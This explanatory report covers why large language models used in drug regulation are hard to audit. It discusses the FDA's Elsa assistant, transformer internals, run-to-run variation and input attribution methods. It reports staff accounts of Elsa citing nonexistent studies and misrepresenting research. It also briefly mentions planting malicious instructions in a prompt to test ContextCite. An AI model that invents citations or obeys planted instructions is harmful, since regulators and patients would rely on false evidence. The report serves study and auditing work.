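# The opacity of large language models in regulatory decisions: tracing outputs to inputs and judging unreliable training data

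## Where language model outputs enter regulatory decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then adapt to follow instructions, such as to read a report of a suspected drug side effect and label it "serious" or "not serious". Companies that make medicines and medical devices now use language models for this kind of work, as do the agencies that regulate them. Some of the information regulators use to make decisions therefore comes from a calculation that nobody can follow from input to output as they could a formula. Developers also mostly do not disclose the text they used to train the model. Opacity means that the people who must judge an output cannot establish how the model produced it.

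The side-effect labeller is an invented example, but the job is real. Reports reach drug companies from doctors, pharmacists, patients and relatives, many of them in free text, and somebody has to sort them, because drug-safety rules generally put serious cases on a faster reporting schedule than the rest. "Serious" has a technical meaning here. It covers death, danger to life, admission to hospital and lasting disability, among a few other outcomes, and has little to do with how bad the patient felt. Take this report:

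> Woman, 71. Dizzy since starting the new tablets. Fell on Thursday, admitted to hospital overnight. Home now and feels fine.

The correct label is "serious" because the patient was admitted to hospital. If the model outputs "not serious", the report goes into the slow queue. If the tablets are making old people fall, the regulator then learns of it later than it should.

The model handles this report as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It uses the sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The pick can involve chance, which is one reason the same question may get different answers. The calculation depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the model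 over a huge general collection of text and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, say ten thousand old side-effect reports with the labels that safety staff gave them.

A company can also leave the parameters unchanged and guide the model through the prompt, the text the model receives each time someone uses it. The labeller's prompt would contain the instruction, perhaps the legal definition of "serious", and the report. With retrieval, software also searches a document collection, such as the company's safety manual, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. A wrong label may therefore come from the report, the instruction, a badly chosen passage, the fine-tuning examples or the pretraining text. Many companies build on a foundation model,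 a general-purpose model from another supplier, so they know their own prompts and fine-tuning examples but very little about the other data used to train it.

### When the sponsor uses the model

An LLM's output can enter a regulatory decision in two ways. The sponsor (the company or person that submits evidence about a product) may use an LLM to produce that evidence, or the agency may use one to review what sponsors submit.

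The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed sponsors' use of AI in a non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers models that produce information or data to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its examples include predicting how a drug behaves in the body, analysing data from digital health devices, choosing manufacturing conditions, and processing side-effect reports once a drug is on sale, which is the labeller's job.

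The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI used only for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, as long as that use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This distinction is not easy to apply to LLMs. A model used to write up the side effects observed in a trial is only drafting, but if its text omits one of them, the regulator reads a false account of the trial. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure whether the draft covers their use to ask early.

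Two details in the footnotes matter for the labeller. First, the FDA counts as regulatory decision-making both its own determinations and the actions companies take to meet its requirements, including requirements that apply after a drug goes on sale. The company's choice to put the 71-year-old's report in the slow queue therefore counts, even though no official took part in it. Second, companies remain responsible for meeting the reporting rules whatever technology they use, but they generally do not submit documentation of their safety-monitoring processes. They keep it under their own operating procedures and provide it on request, for instance at an inspection. An inspector may therefore first encounter the model after it has labelled many thousands of reports, and will depend on whatever records the company chose to keep.

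A medical device may itself contain a language model. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the risks listed in the paper include hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources) and limited visibility into third-party foundation models. The FDA requests comments in the paper and sets no rules, but it officially acknowledges that a device maker may be unable to describe the main component of its device.

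### When the agency uses the model: Elsa

The FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025. In the announcement, the FDA described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising, and mentioned its use in reviewing clinical protocols, comparing drug labels, choosing sites to inspect, and summarising adverse events for safety assessments. The two routes can meet in this last use, when a company's model labels an adverse event report and the agency's model later summarises it with hundreds of others for a reviewer who has read none of them.

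Two days after the launch, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful while others described wrong answers. On 23 July, CNN published a more damaging account based on interviews with six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, some of them valued Elsa for meeting notes and summaries, but three told CNN that it cited studies that do not exist and misrepresented research. Employees also got wrong answers to simple factual questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for use in children. The CNN article, as republished by NBC Palm Springs (2025), adds that Elsa had no access to many of the documents that reviewers need. This may partly explain the errors, since a model can produce a fluent sentence about a document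 it cannot access.

The FDA responded mostly by criticizing CNN's reporting. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told Engadget that CNN had taken information "out of context" and had relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. When Gizmodo asked which points were wrong, the FDA's spokesman did not address the question. A senior official did concede that Elsa is "no different" from other language models in its tendency to hallucinate. Gizmodo attributes this remark to Makary, while The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* attributes it to Jeremy Walsh, the agency's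 AI chief.

Three anonymous accounts make it likely that Elsa produced false references, and the official concession makes it even more likely, but neither side gives an error rate in these press accounts. According to NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software*, Makary also told CNN that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", which included finding studies. An invented reference does the most direct harm when staff are searching for studies.

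Elsa has changed a great deal since. On 6 May 2026 the FDA (2026) announced version 4.0 together with HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that merges more than 40 formerly separate sources of application and submission data. Staff used to upload documents into each chat, but the agency has begun to connect Elsa to HALO so that they can query the data directly. In Walsh's words, "Elsa sits on top of our data". Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that by then the FDA had also replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The complaints of July 2025 therefore concern a different system and are weak evidence about how version 4.0 performs. Better access to documents should remove one cause of error, but Athni points out that a single platform introduces another, because a mistake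 in retrieval or synthesis can spread through the review pipeline when earlier it would have stayed within one query.

The FDA says its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". A reviewer with enough time can check the inputs and outputs, though whether reviewers do so reliably is an empirical question. The claim that they verify analytic processes is harder to believe if it is meant to include the model's own calculation.

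Officials gave more detail at a food and drug law conference in 2026, according to the law firm Skadden. Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, said the FDA's models retrieve information from specific datasets and are not fine-tuned on companies' proprietary data. The models connect to those datasets through a standard, the Model Context Protocol, that leaves an audit trail. The trail can show which documents went into the prompt, but not what the model did with them. Steven Musser, a senior official in the foods programme, said a tool may report that a hundred papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without accounting for the quality of the studies, and that its outputs can vary from one query to the next. The FDA has built an automated framework, REN Bench, to test model outputs against its own datasets. Officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with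 warning letters about promotional material, although the agency had publicly denied using it for enforcement communications.

Three of the officials behind this programme have since left: Walsh, Mantha and Makary, who stepped down in May 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft guidance names as a contact, as saying it was now unclear who led and governed AI across the agency. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority, and in September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI and appointed Jared Seehafer to it, as BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* reported. Diamantas's resignation takes effect on 4 December 2026, and Sara Brenner is to succeed him, again as acting commissioner, according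 to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*.

The agency has kept using its AI tools throughout. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) summarises the agency's November statement that staff can use them in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, and that two councils oversee this use. The term "super intelligence" comes from a September 2026 executive order, under which the FDA has used it in place of "artificial intelligence" since November. The order gives the new term the statutory definition of the old one, so the rest of this report uses "artificial intelligence".

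The same problem arises in public administration wherever officials base decisions on text that a model has sorted or summarised. Skadden reports that Elsa already helps with freedom-of-information requests, for example by determining whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application, which affects what the agency may release. The news outlet NOTUS found that a report published by a US government health commission in May 2025 cited at least seven studies that did not exist, but Gizmodo notes that nobody knew whether the commission had used Elsa to write it.

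### What makes the outputs hard to judge

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA lists four difficulties with AI models. The agency wrote the guidance for sponsors, but the difficulties apply equally to Elsa.

Training data vary in quality, size and representativeness, which can bias a model and cast doubt on its results. The FDA therefore wants the data to be fit for use, meaning relevant to the task and reliable (accurate, complete and traceable). A company could check ten thousand old side-effect reports against that standard, but not pretraining text that its supplier keeps secret.

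It may also be difficult to understand how developers built a model and how it reaches its conclusions. To address this, the FDA asks for "methodological transparency", for instance a description in the submission of how the model was developed. But even a full account of how a company built its labeller would not explain why the report of the woman who fell got the label it did.

The accuracy of a model in use can also be hard to interpret, explain or quantify. Suppose the labeller was right on 96 of 100 test reports. That figure alone doesn't show whether it has labelled a new report correctly, and its accuracy may differ on reports unlike those in the test.

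Performance may also change over time because new inputs differ from the training data, which the FDA calls data drift. This would happen to the labeller if it had been trained on letters from doctors and patients began sending short, informal reports through a phone app. Performance can also change because a tool's owner replaces the whole model but keeps the tool's name, as Elsa's history illustrates.

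The FDA has responded to these difficulties with a seven-step framework for deciding whether to trust a model in one defined use. Someone who must explain a particular output will also want to trace it to its inputs. For example, an auditor who finds the 71-year-old's report in the slow queue, labelled "not serious", might ask which part of the input mattered. The phrase "feels fine" may have affected the label more than "admitted to hospital overnight", or retrieval may have put an outdated page of the safety manual into the prompt. Input attribution methods score each part of a prompt by how much it affected the output. Anyone who can run the model can try the crudest method, which is to delete the last sentence and see whether the label changes.

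She may instead ask what the model computed between the prompt and the label. It might have picked out the hospital admission but misapplied the definition of "serious". Or it might have relied on a shortcut, such as a link between calm wording and minor events, in which case it will also get the next calmly worded report wrong. To find out, she needs the model's parameters and the intermediate values of the calculation. A company that only sends prompts to a supplier's model over the internet has neither.

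She may instead ask which training data influenced the label. If safety staff once marked overnight admissions as "not serious", and those reports went into the fine-tuning set, the model may have reproduced their mistake, and the company should correct the old labels and retrain. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples affected an output, and by how much. The company has the fine-tuning examples, but usually only the supplier has the pretraining text.

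An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The auditor may learn that "feels fine" changed the label without learning why those words influence the model so much or which text it learned the association from. All three questions concern a single report, so to find out how often the labeller puts a hospital admission in the slow queue, she would have to test it on many reports whose correct labels she already knows.

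## Why a language model's output cannot be checked step by step

An auditor can check a linear risk score with pencil and paper. Suppose the drug company sorted its side-effect reports with such a score instead of a language model. A member of staff reads each report and notes which of four facts it contains, and the score adds a fixed number of points for each:

> score = 5 × (admitted to hospital) + 2 × (over 65) + 1 × (fell) − 1 × (recovered)

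Each bracket equals 1 if the report contains the fact and 0 if it does not, and a total of 4 or more means "serious". The report of the 71-year-old woman who fell gets 5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 7. Without the hospital admission it would get 2, so the admission decided the label. The auditor can also see that age adds two points to every report about an older patient, and object that the legal definition of "serious" does not mention age. The score may be a poor one, and the member of staff may misread a report, but the auditor can trace every point in the total to its source, and each fact changes the total by the same amount for every patient.

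### From the report to the label

A language model receives the words of the report instead of four ticked boxes. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for each step of a transformer's calculation. The sizes below are for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is old, but Meta published its dimensions.

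The model first replaces each token with a list of 8,192 numbers, called an embedding. It looks these up in a table that has a row for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. At this stage "admitted" has the same numbers whether a patient was admitted to hospital or admitted to skipping her tablets. The lists then pass through 80 layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in each list twice.

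The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has 64 attention heads. For a given token, a head scores that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of the tokens' lists. So the list for "hospital" can pick up information from "admitted", and the list for the last token of the prompt can pick up information from the whole report.

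The second addition comes from a feed-forward network. It multiplies the token's list by learned weights to get 28,672 values, then passes them through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, which the network multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the token's list.

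After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

> probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

If the token that begins the label "serious" has the highest probability, the software will usually pick it.

Because every layer works by addition, Ferrando and colleagues can rewrite a token's final score as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. For the Llama model, the sum has 80 × 64 + 80 + 1 = 5,201 terms. The model also rescales its lists by a factor that depends on the lists themselves, so the sum is exact only if one holds that factor fixed. In form, the sum resembles a very long risk score.

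Unlike the points in a risk score, the terms that add up to a language model's output correspond to parts of the model rather than facts about the patient, and their sizes are not fixed. A hospital admission always adds five points to the risk score, but the term for an attention head in layer 40 varies from report to report because it depends on how the previous 39 layers processed the whole text.

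A single invented neuron shows the problem. Let *a* equal 1 if the report contains "admitted" and *h* equal 1 if it contains "hospital", and let the neuron's activation be *a* + *h* − 1, or zero if that is negative. A report with both words gives an activation of 1. "Admitted she had skipped doses" gives 0, and so does "felt dizzy while visiting her sister in hospital". So "admitted" contributes 1 if "hospital" is also there and nothing if it isn't. In the 71-year-old's report, deleting either word takes the activation from 1 to 0, so each word seems to account for all of it. The two effects add up to 2, although the activation is only 1. Attention produces a similar dependence. Since a head's shares must sum to one, adding "feels fine" to the report reduces other words' shares, even though those words haven't changed.

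People do cope with interactions when there are only a few of them. Here the number is far too large. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated the work needed to process one token as

> operations ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × width

where context length is the number of tokens in the text and width is the length of each token's list. The factor of two in the first term is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters therefore needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens the second term adds only about 1.3 billion. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years for a single token. There are larger models too: Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026),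 in *Tracing the Data Trail*, give 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-R1 and 1 trillion for Kimi K2, although both of these use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

### Why a neuron rarely has one meaning

There is probably no neuron for "hospital admission" that an auditor could check to avoid most of this arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may be active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

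The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as "this text mentions a hospital", and a dimension is one position in the list of numbers. If every feature had a neuron to itself, the network would soon run out of neurons. It can represent more features if each corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and these directions can overlap a little.

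In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

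Features represented this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, a simple reading of its neighbour gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even if the neighbour is absent. Nonlinear functions can filter out such small false readings, and rare features seldom cause interference at the same time. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

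Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy networks to real ones. But part of the argument does not depend on experiments. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features far outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. Whether the features can be separated again is an empirical question, and sparse autoencoders are one tool for trying to find them.

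### What a complete record would contain

Anyone who has the parameters can save every intermediate number in the calculation, run the same prompt again and check each multiplication. In the Llama model, the neuron activations alone come to about 2.3 million numbers per token (80 × 28,672). A record of the calculation would help an inspector who suspected that the company had changed a label afterwards or run a different model from the one in its documents.

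She could not tell from it whether the model had applied the legal definition of "serious" or had relied on the calm wording of "feels fine", because no number in it has a name like "hospital admission" or "tone". The record of the risk score explains the result only because people chose and named the four facts before any calculation.

A large language model's billions of parameters and dozens of layers are a much better explanation than randomness for why its output cannot be checked step by step. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, mentions both features. But it also says that a reviewer with enough time can trace a conventional algorithm from input to output, whereas the outputs of LLMs are probabilistic and "therefore defy step by step tracing". The calculation that produces the probabilities is deterministic. Randomness enters when the software picks a token,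 and the software can log the random number it used. A company could remove randomness altogether and get the same label every time, but the label would be no easier to explain.

### Why the same report can get two labels

Variation between runs is a separate problem from opacity, but it makes auditing harder because the auditor may not be able to reproduce the output she is investigating. The main source of variation is usually sampling, the random choice of each token. If the model gives "serious" a probability of 90% and "not serious" 10%, about one run in ten will put the 71-year-old's report in the slow queue. The software divides all the scores by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely. At temperature zero, the software always picks that token.

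Most language model services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should in theory always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

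Thinking Machines argues that the same input can produce different outputs mostly because a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so in a close case the label on a side-effect report could depend on how many other people were using the supplier's model at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the order in which parallel processors finish, but Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly wrong because the standard calculation of an output does not depend on that order.

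Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

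Making outputs repeatable slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports smaller slowdowns for another serving program, mostly between 25% and 45%. A company that runs its own model can therefore have repeatable outputs if it accepts slower ones, but a company that rents a model depends on its supplier. Repeatability is also no longer guaranteed if the hardware or software changes, or if the supplier updates the model.

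The labeller should vary less than the Feynman answers did, because a one-word label has far fewer chances for a near-tie between tokens than a 1,000-token answer, where each divergence also changes the text after it. This advantage is smaller if the labeller writes out its reasoning before the label.

Being able to repeat a calculation on one exact text does not help when two people describe the same event in different words. Someone using the risk score gives "taken into hospital for the night" and "admitted to hospital overnight" the same five points, provided they understand both phrases. A language model processes the phrases as different sequences of tokens, so the whole calculation changes.

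Studies differ on how much rewording a question affects a model's accuracy. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, while five stayed within the normal range and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the accuracy of two models fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on a set of paraphrased science questions, but both models had only 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

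Such drops may occur because the models saw the original questions during training and partly memorised them. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that the models it tested also often got the original wording wrong and a paraphrase right, which memorisation would not explain.

Two studies from late 2026 found different effects from rewording prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models to choose whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Another model reworded the prompts, and 262 pairs remained after the researchers discarded rewrites that failed their checks. The rewording made no statistically reliable difference to how often the models put the living being first, though the researchers add that other rewordings might. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creative answers. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original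 prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings, the largest change among the models tested. Wording can affect a creative answer more than it can affect a choice between two labels.

None of these studies used side-effect reports. The result for the four models is the most encouraging for the labeller, because it also concerns a choice between two options. But an average can stay stable even when individual answers flip, if the flips in each direction cancel out. The company would need to count how many answers flip on its own reports.

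### What disclosure could cure

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in machine-learning systems. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is a lack of the technical expertise needed to read what is available. The third is that the systems calculate over many more dimensions than people can reason about.

Disclosure could remove the secrecy. If the labeller's supplier published the model's parameters, a researcher could examine the calculation. If it published the training data, she could look for the sources of an error, but Hohensinner and colleagues note that major developers keep this data secret. Disclosure alone would not give an inspector trained in pharmacy the expertise to use this material. The inspector would need time to learn how transformers work, or a colleague who already knows. Even if that colleague had every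 file from the supplier, the mismatch of scale would remain.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that the practical limits go beyond what Burrell called "technical illiteracy". Even a technically competent person may be unable to work through a model because it has too many weights and connections, or because its developers retrain it every few weeks, so that a review is out of date before it is finished.

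### Opaque in principle, or not yet understood

Wood and Rebera also make the stronger claim that virtually all systems trained on large datasets, including LLMs, are opaque in principle as well as in practice. By this they mean that perhaps no human, not even a developer, can understand them. The auditor's difficulty might be temporary if LLMs are just not yet understood, but if Wood and Rebera are right, better tools will never fully explain the labeller.

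They give several possible reasons for opacity in principle. One is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws behind a system. That would make the system opaque only for now, and the formulas of a transformer are already in textbooks. Another is that a system may rewrite its own program while it runs, so that nobody can establish afterwards what code was running. An ordinary LLM does not do this, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers prompts, and the company can keep a copy of them.

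Wood and Rebera rely more heavily on the fact that machine learning sets part of the program without human oversight, so people may not know which elements came from their own choices and which from statistical patterns in the data. This is true, and it explains why there is no design document to consult, but it doesn't follow that nobody can find out how the program works. Physiologists can explain how the human heart pumps blood, even though nobody designed it.

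Their remaining reason, that a system may have many connected layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify, is harder to answer. Elhage and colleagues assume that a network's activations break down into features that people can understand one at a time, and they think this property is probably widespread. If so, superposition makes the features hard but not impossible to find, since mathematicians know conditions under which a sparse signal can be recovered from a compressed version of it. But Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of a feature, and they allow that a network may contain features for which people have no concept. For example, the labeller might rely on a statistical pattern in side-effect reports that no pharmacist would recognise.

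Wood and Rebera have not shown that LLMs are opaque in principle, but nobody has shown that researchers will one day understand them fully either. Any account of the labeller short enough to read will be an approximation, because it will leave out nearly all of the 140 billion operations behind each token. An auditor can still test it. If the company claims that its labeller works by detecting hospital admissions, she can write twenty reports that describe an admission in unusual words and twenty that mention a hospital although nobody was admitted, then check whether the labels are consistent with the claim.

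## Measuring which parts of the input changed the output

An auditor can also start from a single report and look for the words that produced its label. Some input attribution methods score the parts of a prompt by removing them and running the model again. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, or fit a simple formula to the model's answers.

She must first decide what counts as the output and as a part of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both choices among the main difficulties of using these methods on LLMs, because a model produces a sequence of tokens, and a part could be anything from a token to a retrieved document. The labeller's output is easy to define as f, the probability of "serious". For a written summary, researchers usually use the probability that the model would write the same summary again, which they get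 by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Leave-one-out is the crude method of deleting something and looking at the label again, done for every part in turn:

> leave-one-out score = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without the part)

Suppose a new report contains the words "admitted to hospital for a planned procedure". A hospital admission normally makes a case serious, but an operation that the patient had booked before taking the drug is not a side effect of it. Call "admitted to hospital" phrase A and "for a planned procedure" phrase B. The auditor runs the labeller on four versions of the report and gets these invented results:

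| Phrases in the report | Probability of "serious" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.3 |

Deleting A from the full report lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, so A's score is +0.2. Deleting B instead raises it from 0.3 to 0.8, so B's score is −0.5, and B mattered more by this measure.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. For a prompt, one imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order:

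> Shapley value of a part = average over all orders of [f(after adding it) − f(before adding it)]

Two phrases, A and B, can be added in two orders. Adding A first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, a change of +0.7. Adding A after B raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of +0.2, so A's average effect is +0.45. Adding B first changes nothing, and adding it after A lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, so B's average effect is −0.25, which is smaller in size than A's.

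Both methods' scores are correct. Separately, A adds 0.7 and B adds nothing, but together they add only 0.2, which is 0.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out subtracts the whole 0.5 from both phrases (0.7 − 0.5 and 0 − 0.5), so its scores sum to −0.3, which doesn't match the change in output between any two versions of the report. Shapley values subtract half of the 0.5 from each phrase, so they sum to 0.2, the total change from a report with neither phrase to a report with both. The leave-one-out score is the one needed to find out what would happen without B. Shapley values are needed to divide up the total, though splitting the 0.5 evenly is a convention.

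Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods have the same form, a starting value plus one number for each part of the input that is present. They then used results from game theory to argue that only Shapley values meet certain reasonable conditions on those numbers.

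Scoring each part of the input separately can hide combined effects that an auditor needs to see. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words singly credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, when only the combination is positive. SPEX looks for such combinations by masking chosen sets of words. Because few combinations usually matter, it can handle about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods for finding combinations handled about 20. It also predicted the effect of masking up to 20% better than single-word scores did. By the paper's formula, however, an input of 1,000 parts takes tens of thousands of model runs.

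All these methods need repeated runs and a probability from each. SPEX has worked even on GPT-4o mini, whose parameters are secret. If a supplier returns only labels, the company can turn sampling on, run each version of the input many times and count how often each label appears. After 100 runs, an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so this approach detects only large effects.

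### Following the slope

Gradient methods use the model's parameters instead of repeated runs. A gradient is a list of slopes, each one the rate at which f changes as one number in a token's embedding changes. Software gets all the slopes at once by working backwards through the layers, so it does not need a separate run for every part of the prompt. A common score multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the results for the token:

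> gradient × input = sum over the token's numbers of (number × slope)

A slope measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole phrase. If the labeller already assigns a label 99.9% probability, the slopes may be close to zero for every word, including the one that made the probability so high.

Gradient × input can also produce scores that add up to more than the activation they are meant to explain. The invented neuron from earlier has an activation of *a* + *h* − 1, or zero if that is negative. When "admitted" and "hospital" are both present, the activation is 1 and the slope for each word is 1, so each word gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2.

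Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this double counting. It starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the slopes on the way:

> score of number i = (x_i − b_i) × average slope of f in direction i between b and x

Here x is the input and b is the baseline. For the neuron, the baseline contains neither word. Along the first half of the path from b to x, the activation and both slopes are zero. Along the second half, both slopes are 1. Each slope therefore averages 0.5 over the whole path, so each word gets a score of 0.5 and the scores sum to the activation. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness that Shapley values also have.

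Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. Software approximates the average by sampling points along the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole model.

### Fitting a simple formula

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a complicated model by imitating it near one input. The software makes many altered copies of the report, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results:

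> f ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if the copy contains that part and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w that minimize the squared errors, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and these weights are the scores.

The formula fitted to the four versions of the hospital report, all counted equally, is 0.225 + 0.45A − 0.25B. Its weights equal the Shapley values because there are only two phrases and each version counts equally. However, the formula fits poorly. Every prediction is wrong by 0.125, and for a report with B alone it predicts a negative probability, −0.025. No straight-line formula can represent phrases that change each other's effect, but a LIME user can measure how badly the formula fits before relying on its weights.

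*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to passages in a model's prompt. Suppose retrieval has added 98 sentences from the company's safety manual to the labeller's prompt. ContextCite makes random versions of the prompt, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and measures how probable the original answer is under each version. It converts each probability p into log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value, so the formula cannot predict an impossible probability. It then fits the formula with LASSO, a procedure that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

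Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on responses from two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and similarity of wording. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and when these changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This is the most useful result here for the labeller, because an outdated rule in a safety manual, like a planted instruction, is one sentence that overrides the rest. ContextCite finds the sentences that caused an answer, but those sentences may not support it.

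The costs differ enormously on a long document. These are for the 98 sentences:

| Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | 99 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | Output probabilities | 2⁹⁸ runs, about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Gradient × input | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass per step, often 20 steps or more |
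| ContextCite | Output probabilities | 32 to 256 runs in the published tests |

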